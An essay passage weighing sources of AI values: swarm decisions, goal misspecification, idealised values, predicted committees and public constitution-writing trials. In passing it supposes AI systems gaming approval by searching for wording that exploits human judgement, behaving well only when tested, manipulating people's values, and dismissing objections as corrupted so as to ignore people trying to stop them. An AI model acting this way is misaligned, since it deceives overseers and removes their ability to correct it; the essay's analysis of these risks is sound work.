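Suppose ten of the villagers all pull equally hard and there is no weighting. Four want a playground, three want a new church roof and three want heating for the hall. The screen has six evenly spaced places for options, like the even numbers on a clock face. If the playground is at twelve o'clock, the roof at four and the heating at eight, the forces add up to a small pull towards the playground. But if the heating is at six o'clock, its supporters pull directly against the playground's, and the puck heads roughly towards the roof. The villagers could see this and adjust their magnets, but they would be reacting to a lead created by the layout of the screen.

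The weighting also requires someone to decide which movements count as conviction. A villager with arthritis who moves her magnet slowly might seem half-hearted, and so might one who hesitates because she takes both sides seriously. The developers could correct for these cases, but each correction would be another decision about whose pull should count for more. The villagers would also find it much harder to check the result than to recount a show of hands.

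Tracking behaviour doesn't solve this problem. Rosenberg and Willcox believe it reveals people's authentic intentions, but what the nurse on her sofa revealed by tapping on one more clip wasn't what she valued most. Someone with less than a minute to respond to a moving puck may be showing a quick preference, or just a wish to be on the winning side.

This problem is worse in the conversational version, because people depend on language models to hear one another. Rosenberg wanted to avoid relying on values that developers instil in AI, yet a model's training affects which points it selects as important. If the model tended to leave religious arguments out of its summaries, those arguments would stop spreading in all 200 subgroups at once, and the members might never notice. Rosenberg's safeguard is that ideas spread only if people find them convincing, but this doesn't protect arguments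 that people never hear.

Selecting points that challenge a subgroup is also a choice about the purpose of the discussion. It could help a group find a mistake in its reasoning, but it could also give a view held by three people far more attention than its support justifies, which is a drawback if the aim is to find out what the group wants.

Voting has design choices too, and Rosenberg and Willcox cite Condorcet's 18th-century discovery that majority voting can give irrational results even when every voter is rational. So these objections show a need to test how faithfully swarms reflect their members' values, not that swarms are worse than votes. Rosenberg and Willcox have begun this testing with an experiment in which swarms beat three voting methods at finding the option with the highest total payout.

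### Staying ahead of AI

The argument also requires the group to be the more capable mind. Connecting people does not guarantee this, even when the alternative is one well-informed person. In *Swarm Intelligence in Animal Groups*, Katsikopoulos and King (2010) used simple models to compare a group that pools its information with one that follows an expert. The expert was almost always more accurate for one-off choices between two options, but the pattern changed when the decision was repeated. In 2023, Rosenberg reported that a conversational swarm beat ChatGPT at estimating the number of gumballs in a jar, but AI has improved a lot since then.

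Swarms also take a lot of people's time. The company whose AI makes 100 consequential decisions a day would need about 83 hours of human attention a day if fifty people spent a minute moving the puck for each decision, compared with 50 hours for a single approver on Schulman's leash. Five-minute conversations among 25 people would take more than 200 hours. A company could spare that much time for its yearly strategy but not for each large payment.

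Rosenberg has partly moved from competing with AI to including it by adding contributor agents. He expects AI to make a group's solutions smarter and people to make them wiser. This could work well as long as people can judge what the agents tell them. If the agents come to know far more than the group's members, the members may simply accept the agents' advice, and the company will have little reason to pay for their time.

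### Shared interests and shared values

Times Higher Education's *Honeybee Democracy* lists the lessons that Seeley draws from bees, and the first is to form a group with shared interests. Bees have this advantage over people. The bees in a colony are sisters, and none can survive without the others. They disagree about which site is best, but they all need a safe, dry home. As a review of Seeley's book in The New Republic points out, bees therefore have to combine only their beliefs, whereas people often have to combine conflicting preferences too.

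If the villagers disagree about what a roof would cost, pooling their knowledge could settle it. But they might also disagree about whether the church deserves the money. A swarm can find an answer that most of them will accept, but they can't check afterwards whether they chose well, as one can by inspecting the hollow tree that bees choose. The bees' success is therefore much stronger evidence for Rosenberg's claim that groups can be intelligent than for his claim that they will be aligned with human values.

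He also moves quickly from the values of a group to those of humanity. If a bank uses Thinkscape to let 300 managers decide which branches to close, the managers' values and interests will affect the decision. If a closure means that a pensioner has to travel twenty miles to pay in a cheque, her values and interests will affect it only if some of the managers care about her.

Even when a group includes everyone affected, its decisions can be no better than the values its members share. Rosenberg hopes that combining diverse perspectives on values and morals will make people wiser, and it might if some members can see what is wrong with the others' views. But suppose all the villagers, including the owner of an empty cottage, want to refuse the cottage to a family because of the family's religion. The puck would reach "refuse" within seconds, with a high Brainpower score, and every villager's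 values would have entered the decision.

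## The objection that people may not specify good values

The villagers who want to keep a family out of the cottage know what they are asking for, and it is bad. People can also ask for bad things without meaning to, because they may forget to mention something they care about or misjudge a situation unlike any they have met before. Some of these problems are reasons to involve people more closely, while others have led critics to propose that AI should aim at better values than people hold now.

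### Leaving something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a robot whose goal covers only some of the things its owner cares about. In their model, more of each thing is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The robot keeps improving the world as measured by its goal and ignores everything else.

Their example is a system that ranks posts for an online community. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of posts and the community's well-being. They include only the first two in its goal because these are easier to measure. The total value rises, levels off and then falls. The same thing happens whichever two they choose.

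An example with two goods shows why. Suppose a head teacher asks an AI system to plan a school timetable that will raise exam results. She cares just as much about her pupils' curiosity, but nobody measures it. Let x be exam results and y be curiosity, and let the value to her be x + y. Time and money limit the school to x² + y² ≤ 100, the same kind of limit as in the online community example.

| | Exam results (x) | Curiosity (y) | Value to the head (x + y) |
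|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Year 1 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Year 2 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| Year 3 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Year 4 | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| Year 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Exam results improve every year, so the system keeps succeeding by its own measure. In the first year the head benefits too, because the school gains 3.2 in results and loses only 1.6 in curiosity. In the last year it gains 0.4 and loses 2.8. The system doesn't stop earlier because it can still trade any remaining curiosity for better marks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem generalises this result to say that if the robot settles anywhere, everything missing from its goal will be at its minimum.

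In the example, curiosity can't fall below zero, so the damage is limited. Their main theorem covers things that can get much worse. Let U(s) be the human's utility in state s, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that the state is possible. Suppose that for every level of utility u, the set

{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }

is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Then any goal that leaves something out will eventually bring utility down to u or lower, however low u is, as long as something the goal omits can fall far enough. The converse is also true, so the theorem identifies exactly when this guarantee of disaster holds. Diminishing returns, where each extra unit is worth less relative to what it costs, are typical of the cases that qualify.

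One remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything its goal doesn't mention. Any improvement in exam results would then be a real improvement. But this school is already at its limit, so with curiosity fixed at 9.6 its results would stay at 2.8. In practice the robot would also have to protect many things that nobody has written down, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult.

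The other remedy is to let the human change the goal over time. The head could stop the system in year 2, when she would value a little more of either good equally. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates can guarantee improvement if the goal always names the things that currently give her the most value for the resources they use. The system must also waste nothing, change the world slowly enough for her to react, and leave her free to change its goal. If it might waste resources, for example by destroying a lot of curiosity for a tiny gain in marks, she can guarantee against loss only by switching it off immediately.

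This strengthens the case for letting people correct a system, but the argument depends on what the supervisor can see. The human in the model observes the whole state of the world at every check, including the things she left out of the goal. A head teacher who reads only the exam results will be pleased in year 4, because the results don't show that the children have stopped asking questions. Someone has to sit in on lessons to notice that.

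### Judging badly in unfamiliar conditions

Noticing a change is only useful if people can judge whether it is good. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and an attacker can design inputs, called adversarial examples, that reliably cause errors. People also learned their values in a fairly narrow range of conditions, and their judgement may be just as unreliable outside that range.

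Suppose a woman is playing a game on a very powerful computer and discovers that it has evolved creatures that seem to have feelings. Would it be all right to switch it off? What if she saved the game first but never intended to resume it, or if identical creatures were living in thousands of other copies? Most people have never had to think about anything like this, and their first reactions are unreliable. Leaving the game running could also be wrong, because it might use resources that could do far more good elsewhere. If an AI system asked for her approval, her answer would be close to a guess.

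Wei Dai writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that a better answer about the welfare of AI systems would probably require understanding consciousness, which philosophers have been trying to do for a very long time. Some serious risks remain even if AI never seizes power, and he thinks it likely that at least one of them can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause in AI development, perhaps for decades.

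A well-meaning AI could make people's judgement worse. It might give them new powers faster than they could learn to use them, or offer them things they found very hard to resist, as video apps do, but more effectively. Even an honest attempt to find out what people want could go wrong. If the AI tried thousands of possibilities and kept the one people approved of most strongly, it might end up with something that exploited a quirk in human judgement, which is more or less how attackers find adversarial examples. It could also sincerely recommend a moral argument that was extremely persuasive but wrong.

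Other people's AI systems might deliberately try to change someone's values. Such a system can easily measure its success by checking whether she has accepted the new ones. Protecting her is harder because an AI would have to tell manipulation from useful information and honest argument, and nobody knows how to define the difference precisely. It could cut her off from all outside influences, but then she would also stop learning from other people.

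A more hopeful view is that people can often tell when a case is strange, and then stop and reason about it. People whose ancestors lived in small bands have worked out tolerable rules for organ transplants and air traffic, whereas an image classifier can fail on a familiar kind of image after a few pixels are altered. But people had years to argue about transplants and could learn from early mistakes. If AI raised a hundred questions of that size in a year, people might not be able to reason through them fast enough.

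Reasoning alone can also go badly wrong. Someone whose theory of society implies that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age should take his own revulsion as evidence against the theory. Gut reactions and arguments are useful checks on each other, and arguments are especially useful against disgust at people who are merely different. The check fails when both are wrong in the same direction, as when a man reasons his way to what he already wanted. Checking one against the other also takes time, which a 60-second swarm doesn't allow, though a committee that meets for months may talk itself out of a sound first reaction.

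### Sincerely holding bad values

People may also understand a situation fully and still want something terrible. Imagine a sugar planter in 1780 with an obedient AI system that asks him to approve every important action. It proposes buying another forty enslaved people, and he agrees. An assembly or a swarm of planters would have agreed too.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) points out that slavery once seemed normal and harmless, and that many living people remember when Black passengers had to ride at the back of the bus. He sees no reason to think that moral progress has finished. Later generations might be horrified, he suggests, that we kept chimpanzees in cages or sent children to school, for example. A system that faithfully followed today's values could make such practices much harder to abandon.

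A defender of group decisions can reply that the planters left out the people they enslaved, who already knew that slavery was wrong. Giving them an equal say would have changed the decision at once. This is a strong reply, because many of the worst moral errors have been committed against people who had no say. It works less well for a small minority whom everyone else dislikes, because the majority can outvote them, and it doesn't work for chimpanzees, because they can't take part in the decision.

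More time to think might not help either, if people don't use it to question themselves. Morality is partly a way of earning respect, and a community that admires a particular virtue can push it to extremes. In China, the duty to honour one's parents grew until some people cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. To those who admired them, this presumably looked like moral progress. If people like this asked an AI to make them more moral, they might want it to remove their remaining doubts, and an obedient AI would help remove them.

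Helping strangers usually requires some sacrifice. Optimists suggest that powerful AI will change this, because a person who controlled an enormously productive AI could make everyone's life better while giving up almost nothing. They would need to be only slightly more kind than cruel to do so. This might be enough to overcome selfishness, but it doesn't address people who believe that others deserve to suffer, since they would regard the suffering as part of a good outcome.

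### Aiming at idealised values

These problems are the main argument for idealised values. Yudkowsky introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked but hasn't really helped him.

Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should start by working out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would also imagine them growing up further together, because a person who did all this thinking alone might turn out very strangely. The AI would then look for wishes that these improved versions of people shared.

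Fred also wants to kill a man called Steve. He says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real reason is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If he understood himself better and became more like the man he hopes to be, he would be horrified by his plan, so the AI should not count the murder as something he wants. The planter might likewise be horrified by his own views if he knew what life was like for the people he had bought and had time to notice that those views served his financial interests. In that case, an AI could reach the right answer even though the planter, his neighbours and the laws of his country were all wrong.

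The most attractive thing about Yudkowsky's proposal is that it starts from what people care about without treating anyone's present opinions as final, including the programmers'. He complains that people who suggest a short list of moral principles for AI rarely consider what would happen if the list were wrong. Under his scheme, if people's improved selves would reject the scheme itself, the AI should replace itself with something they would prefer or shut down.

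He also suggests that the AI should be more cautious, especially about taking positive action, when an extrapolation is unpredictable, contradicts itself, or ends up so far from a person's present views that they would find it incomprehensible. It should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If people's distant future selves placed a huge value on cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow, the AI might reasonably stop anyone destroying the world's cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill people's lives with them. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear people's wishes were as well as how many people held them, so a strong and clear wish held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. If the extrapolation as a whole was too chaotic, the AI should stop instead of guessing.

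Before Yudkowsky had finished the essay, he decided that the theory's rules for weighing agreement might not belong in the AI's starting procedure. By 2022 he no longer thought developers could make the theory work at their first attempt.

Nick Bostrom discussed a broader version, indirect normativity, in his 2014 book on superintelligence. Pablo's entry *Indirect normativity* in the Effective Altruism Forum's online encyclopaedia describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The reason for doing this, according to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the relevant chapter, is that we may not know what we truly want or what is in our interest. Another encyclopaedia entry, *Principle of epistemic deference*, sets out a related idea from the book, that people should defer to a superintelligence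 whenever feasible because its beliefs are more likely to be true than theirs.

The biggest difficulty is that somebody has to choose the procedure. One woman who wants her brother to become wiser might send him to an internet forum about rational thinking, and another might send hers to church. The brothers would turn out very differently, and each might be grateful afterwards. An AI that extrapolates people's values has to make choices like this for everyone. Yudkowsky accepts that programmers would choose the starting point, and that different reasonable starting points might lead to different results, each satisfactory by its own standards. So the scheme still relies on the judgement of a few people living now, although they choose a method instead of a list of values.

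Making people more like those they wish to be is also risky if some of them wish to be fanatics. Fred is an easy case because he hopes to stop hating people. A man who asks an AI to take away his doubts also has an ideal self, but becoming more like it would make him worse. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that more knowledge and better company would change the man's ideal. That may be true of many people, but nobody has shown that it is true of nearly everyone. If improved people still disagreed about most things, the AI would have little to act on, and decisions would still depend on people's present values.

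Idealised people would also be far removed from the gut reactions that might have warned them of a mistake. Yudkowsky's rule that remote conclusions should mostly be used to block actions, rather than prompt them, helps with this, but blocking an action can also do harm. If idealised people wrongly vetoed a vaccine for reasons nobody could understand, they would do a great deal of damage.

One compromise would keep real people involved but treat their answers as evidence of what improved versions of themselves would want. If AI or propaganda later corrupted the real people's values, the system could disregard their answers and rely on its picture of what the improved versions would want. But the system would have to decide when this had happened. If it could dismiss objections as corrupted, it could ignore anyone who tried to stop it, which is what supporters of human supervision want to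 prevent.

Yudkowsky himself warns people against using this sort of reasoning on each other. He thinks a helpful friend should not go beyond what Fred would readily agree to after hearing the explanation, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's deeper wishes while Fred is protesting. He says different precautions apply to machines. But companies and governments would build the machines and could make the same claim as the politician.

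### Predicting the committee's verdict

Supporters of human involvement sometimes answer that only people can say what human values are, so AI will always have to ask them. The strongest objection accepts that people are the source of human values. Suppose a hospital has a nine-person ethics committee that must approve any major change its AI system proposes. Because the committee is part of the physical world, a sufficiently capable AI could predict its decisions. If its predictions are accurate, the AI can use them as feedback to improve its proposals without consulting the committee.

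On this view, predicting the committee's decisions might even be safer than consulting its nine members. Someone could flatter, bribe or mislead real people, whereas a predicted committee exists only in the AI's calculations. The AI could also predict what the members would say after a month of discussion instead of the hour they actually have. If it can do that, it can presumably also predict what they would say if they were wiser, so the argument leads naturally from human supervision to idealised values.

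But somebody has to check the predictions. Suppose the hospital compares 300 of them with the real committee's verdicts and every one matches. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true error rate could still be about 1%, or 100 wrong answers in 10,000 decisions. That estimate also assumes that new cases resemble the ones tested. The decisions that most need a committee will often have no precedent, and success on 300 requests for new equipment is weak evidence that the AI can predict a verdict on a new kind of treatment.

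The committee's views will also change as its members learn and new members join, so a single test is not enough. And a system that could tell when the hospital was testing it might behave well only during tests. The hospital therefore has good reason to keep asking real people, though not about everything. If the predictions kept passing well-designed tests, the committee could reasonably meet less often and concentrate on difficult cases and random checks.

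An AI that can predict the committee's decisions can also search for wording the committee would approve, which is as dangerous with a predicted committee as with a real one. If the AI tries 10,000 versions of a proposal on its nine imaginary members, it may find one that wins approval by exploiting a weakness in their judgement. The real members would probably approve that version too, so the decision would be bad even though the prediction was accurate.

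Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that an AI should not choose which questions science tries to answer, even if it could predict people's values perfectly. They reason that an AI able to predict an election with certainty could not replace the election by announcing the winner, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They also hold that a community partly forms its values by discussing them, so there may be no settled answer for the AI to find before the discussion.

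Someone who favors prediction could reply that the AI can predict the discussion too, including how it would change people's minds. This answers the second point but not the first. A man still has reason to complain if his wife sells the house without asking him, even if she correctly predicted that he would agree.

Heidari and Mohseni think communities can delegate many routine choices and save discussion for important ones, as legislatures do. They would also welcome AI systems that combine people's preferences and suggest what to study. But they ask that people set the standards for judging these suggestions, have reasons for the ones they adopt, and keep real power to reject them. They admit that human direction can be slow and biased, and that narrow interests can capture it.

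This argument is strongest when several answers are acceptable and the people choosing will live with the result. It is much weaker when people sincerely hold bad values. An assembly of planters could have debated slavery for a month and voted for it by proper procedure, but the vote would have given them no authority over the people they enslaved. Heidari and Mohseni's remedy for poor deliberation is to include more of the people it affects. Including enslaved people would have addressed the problem with the planters' assembly, but nobody has yet found a way to include chimpanzees in deliberation.

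## The case for taking an AI system's values from a public process

Heidari and Mohseni want the people affected by a decision to deliberate about it. People could not deliberate about every answer a chatbot gives, but a representative group could agree on rules for the chatbot in advance. Supporters of this approach think an AI system's values should come from the public rather than from a supervisor, a company or a philosopher.

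### Why ask the public

At present, a few employees at each AI company write the document that sets out how its models should behave. Frazier (2026) objects in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that no formal democratic oversight shaped Claude's constitution or its equivalents at other companies. The companies partly agree. OpenAI, for example, has written that deciding which values AI systems should ultimately embody requires "societal deliberation and collective input".

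One argument for public involvement is fairness. A Catholic nurse and an atheist teacher may never agree about assisted dying, but both might accept rules from a process that gave them an equal chance to speak and vote. Gabriel argued that the task is to find principles people widely regard as fair, rather than to discover the true moral theory and program it into machines. On this view, the public has a better claim to decide than the company because the public has to live with the results, even if it is no wiser.

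Another argument is that people who suffer a harm are often the first to recognise it. A sighted engineer may not think to tell a chatbot to adapt its answers for people who use screen readers, but a blind user will.

Public involvement might also increase trust. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 after the digital minister Audrey Tang and others introduced new ways of consulting citizens. A lot else happened in Taiwan in those six years, so this is weak evidence that consultation increases trust. Greater trust also wouldn't show that an AI system's values are good, since people can trust a system with bad ones.

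A majority may want to treat a minority badly, as the villagers did over the cottage, so most of the procedures below are designed to find rules that different groups support.

### From a sample of people to a trained model

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a language model on rules drawn from the views of members of the public. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe it was the first model trained this way.

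They first recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match by race because the survey company didn't track it. They left out anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter had produced poor data.

The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. Each saw statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

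Next they had to decide which statements had enough support. Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. For each statement s, the researchers then multiplied the estimated chances that a random member of each group g would agree:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)

Group-aware consensus (GAC) multiplies the levels of support in each group. Suppose the larger group has 65% of the participants, and 95% of them support a statement that only 70% of the smaller group supports. The statement has about 86% support overall and scores 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.67. A statement that 86% of each group supports has about the same overall support but scores 0.74. The cut-off in the trial was 0.723, so only the second statement would be included.

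Three researchers then merged similar statements and turned them into instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They used these principles in Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compares pairs of answers against the principles and developers train the final model on those comparisons. The researchers trained a second model the same way on Anthropic's own constitution, so that any difference between the two models would come from the principles.

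The public supplied most of the content, but the researchers shaped the exercise. They wrote 21 statements to get people started, because participants in pilot runs without examples were confused and made suggestions outside its scope. They chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" on the grounds that the model had no means of reporting anything. This was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent with an email account could report illegal activity, so the public's view on whether it should would be important.

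*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would also govern people who rejected them. Group-aware consensus reduces this problem only for minorities that Polis identifies as groups. If 4% of participants are deaf and spread evenly across both groups, all of them could oppose a statement and lower its score only slightly.

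### What changed in the model

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and tended to describe good behaviour rather than forbid bad behaviour. The accessibility principles support the argument that a wider group will notice things a company misses.

The two models were about equally capable. The public model scored 72.3% on a test of language understanding and 85.6% on school mathematics, against 72.4% and 85.2% for the other. It showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. People who chatted with both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

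When Huang and colleagues asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public model refused political questions more often. As a result, its answers matched Americans' opinions slightly less well than the other model's did, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. This is consistent with the participants' request for an impartial chatbot, which wouldn't share their opinions about abortion or taxes.

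None of this shows that the model reliably follows the public's rules. The researchers say they had no direct measure of this, and they wrote some of their prompts to bring out differences. *C3AI* (2025) observed that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle in its constitution. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) partly addresses this gap. It takes models that learned from ratings adjusted to represent American adults and tests them against a 75-clause version of the public constitution. For each clause, GPT-5.2 ranks the models' answers. The ranking can show which model follows a clause best, but that model may still follow it badly, and the result depends on how GPT-5.2 interprets the clause.

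Rules can also conflict. If a man shows the chatbot a hopeless business plan, the "most friendly" response may not be the one that is "as unbiased and objective as possible." The trial left such conflicts to the model, so how it balanced the public's principles depended on its training.

### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues think the statements themselves are the problem. For example, participants in the Anthropic trial agreed that "The AI should always do the right thing", but this statement gives a model almost no guidance. Two people can also vote for it and mean opposite things by it.

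Their alternative, the moral graph, starts with a particular situation. A chatbot interviews each participant about what to pay attention to when answering a certain question, and it records the result on a "values card". One question came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. People whose slogans on abortion are incompatible may still have compatible cards. For example, a chatbot could encourage her to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda, as one card said, and also help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience, as another said.

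Participants then see two cards and say which is wiser for that situation. Each result is a triple (context, card 1, card 2), meaning that people consider card 2 wiser than card 1 in that context. The triples form a network of arrows pointing towards the wisest cards.

This can give a different result from counting preferences. Suppose a parent asks how to deal with a disobedient son. Eighty of a hundred participants begin with a card about firm rules, and twenty with a card about finding out what is upsetting him. A vote would choose firm rules. But if the boy's parents have just separated, many of the eighty might decide that the other card is wiser. The arrow for that context would then point to the card that only twenty people began with. If the boy keeps running into the road, the arrow might point to the card about firm rules instead.

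In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from women who had themselves sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had programmed the software to treat them as experts. This is encouraging because it suggests participants can recognise relevant experience.

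The moral graph is similar to idealised values but less ambitious, because it records which values people now judge wiser and doesn't predict what they would think after long reflection. It therefore can't go much beyond what they can already recognise. A group of sugar planters might well have judged that respect for property was wiser than sympathy for the people they had enslaved. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their method is not well suited to situations that are basically power struggles. They also left training a model on the graph to future work, so the 89% approved of the graph itself, not of a chatbot's behaviour.

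### Testing support for the finished rules

Participants in the Anthropic trial voted on separate statements but not on the constitution as a whole. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) added a final vote on the whole document. They ran their process three times to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts.

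Each run began with 200 to 300 Americans on Remesh, an online discussion platform. They learned about the issue, answered open-ended questions and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could read every answer, so the software estimated how each person would have voted on the ones they hadn't seen. To find answers with support across demographic groups, it ranked each answer by its support in the group that liked it least. An answer that 80% of both women and men support therefore ranks above one that 95% of women and 70% of men support.

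GPT-4 turned the best answers into draft clauses, and the organisers chose among them. Experts such as doctors and United Nations staff improved the draft. The organisers then held a second public dialogue to find remaining objections, and revised the text again. About 1,000 new participants voted on the guidelines after reading them and other people's reasons for and against them.

Each run took about two weeks, cost around $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 people, or less than $7 a person. A citizens' assembly, whose members meet to study and debate an issue, can take months to organise and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Overall support for the guidelines was between 75% and 81%, and was no lower than 70–75% in any group examined, including religious, racial and political groups.

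With 1,000 voters, the margin of error is about three percentage points for the overall figures but much wider for small groups. If a religious group had 50 members in the sample, a result of 70% could be off by 13 points either way. The organisers also found the experts through their own contacts, and Konya works for Remesh, so an independent group should repeat the exercise before anyone relies on it for something important.

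To check for abuses, Konya and colleagues had GPT-4 compare every clause with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and it found no conflicts. But most comparisons were neutral, so the check could rule out little beyond some blatant violations.

High support for a written guideline is also weak evidence of how people would judge a model that followed it. Most voters would probably support a rule telling an assistant to encourage people to see a doctor. They might feel differently if the assistant said this about every mild headache, or said it to a man who couldn't afford a doctor and wanted to know whether his cut needed stitches. Konya and colleagues did not train a model on the guidelines, so voters could not see how one would behave.

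### Voting on results

People can vote on what a system does, rather than on its rules, if they experience the results first. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes how this was tried at DeepMind with a game about sharing money.

Researchers wanted an AI system to design a payout scheme that the players of a four-person game would vote for. One player starts each round with ten coins, and the other three have the same number as each other, between two and ten. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund, the fund grows by 60%, and the scheme divides it among the players.

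It had three standard schemes to beat. If the rich player puts in five of her ten coins and the others each put in both of their two, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Scheme | Shares the fund | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | By the number of coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of one's own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

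All three have drawbacks. The first lets people contribute nothing and still benefit from what others put in, so contributions fall over time. The second preserves the original inequality. The third rewards the poorer players for their effort, but the rich player loses money and has little reason to contribute.

The researchers first recorded real people playing. They used this data to build virtual players that imitated how people played and voted, then trained the AI system to win as many of the virtual players' votes as possible. New groups of real people then played under the AI's scheme and a rival one, and voted for the scheme they wanted in a final round that paid extra money. The researchers used these results to update the virtual players and repeated the process.

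The AI's scheme won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian scheme, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. It resembled the liberal egalitarian scheme, but returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of what they had. When starting inequality was greatest, it won 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian scheme, which was not reliably different from an even split. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour to design schemes and paid them £2 for each vote they won, but 63.3% of a new group of players preferred the AI's scheme.

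This is a small-scale version of predicting the committee's verdict. The virtual voters let the AI try far more schemes than real people would have had time for, and real people then checked the result. The check was good because the players had experienced the effects on their own earnings. A similar check would be much harder to arrange for a rule about medical advice, whose effects might take years to appear.

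The majority vote did not produce a scheme that robbed the rich player, even though the other three players were poorer. The researchers did get something like that when they trained an AI with virtual players who cared only about their own winnings. Its scheme paid nearly everything to the poorer three, and real players disliked it because the rich player soon stopped contributing and everybody lost. The vote protected the rich player only because the others needed her coins. The family that wanted the cottage had nothing to withhold from the villagers, so a similar vote would not have protected it.

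### Whether developers have to listen

A company can run an excellent public process and still ignore the result. OpenAI's largest exercise so far shows how much discretion a company can keep. OpenAI first ran pilot studies, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). It then asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge possible answers to sensitive questions, and reported the results in *Collective alignment* (2025).

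Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of between five and twenty prompts and explained their choices. They didn't read the Model Spec itself. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

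The 80% figure probably overstates slightly how well the Spec matches people's views. OpenAI chose the prompts, and it had earlier trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which may partly explain why the model agreed with people.

OpenAI tried two methods for turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. However, the second method wouldn't work for a million people, because a researcher can't read that many comments.

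OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting the rest. The company says it is less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI changed its guidance on political content for a broad audience, but declined or deferred changes participants supported on tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final wording was what they meant.

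The company had a reasonable argument for keeping control. Someone who sees one tailored political message may find it harmless, and has no reason to consider the effect of a campaign sending ten million of them. But the public could weigh that risk too if it were better informed. If the company can overrule people whenever it knows something they don't, it is consulting the public rather than taking its values from them. Rose, who used to work on public engagement at Meta, writes that companies and governments treated many of the early experiments as "nice to have" and kept them separate from their main decisions.

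OpenAI's next project collects better information but doesn't change who decides. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria that participants use to judge answers, so readers can see why people preferred one answer to another. Scores from these criteria also predicted human rankings that the researchers had held back. The criteria would help outsiders notice when a company had ignored people's reasons, though the company wouldn't have to do anything about it.

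### One public or several

A company usually sells the same model around the world, but most of the trials asked only Americans. This is most awkward for the guidelines on wars and conflicts, because many of the people with most at stake live where the fighting is. Huang and colleagues warn that their constitution probably doesn't reflect what other publics want. OpenAI asked people in 19 countries, but about a third lived in the United States and all had to be able to read English.

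Larger samples are possible. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed representative samples in five countries, 15,000 people in total, and found substantially more variation in their preferences than in the answers of current language models. When a process asks people to choose between a model's answers and those answers are all similar, participants may have no way to show what they want. OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by writing three of its four answers to represent different opinions.

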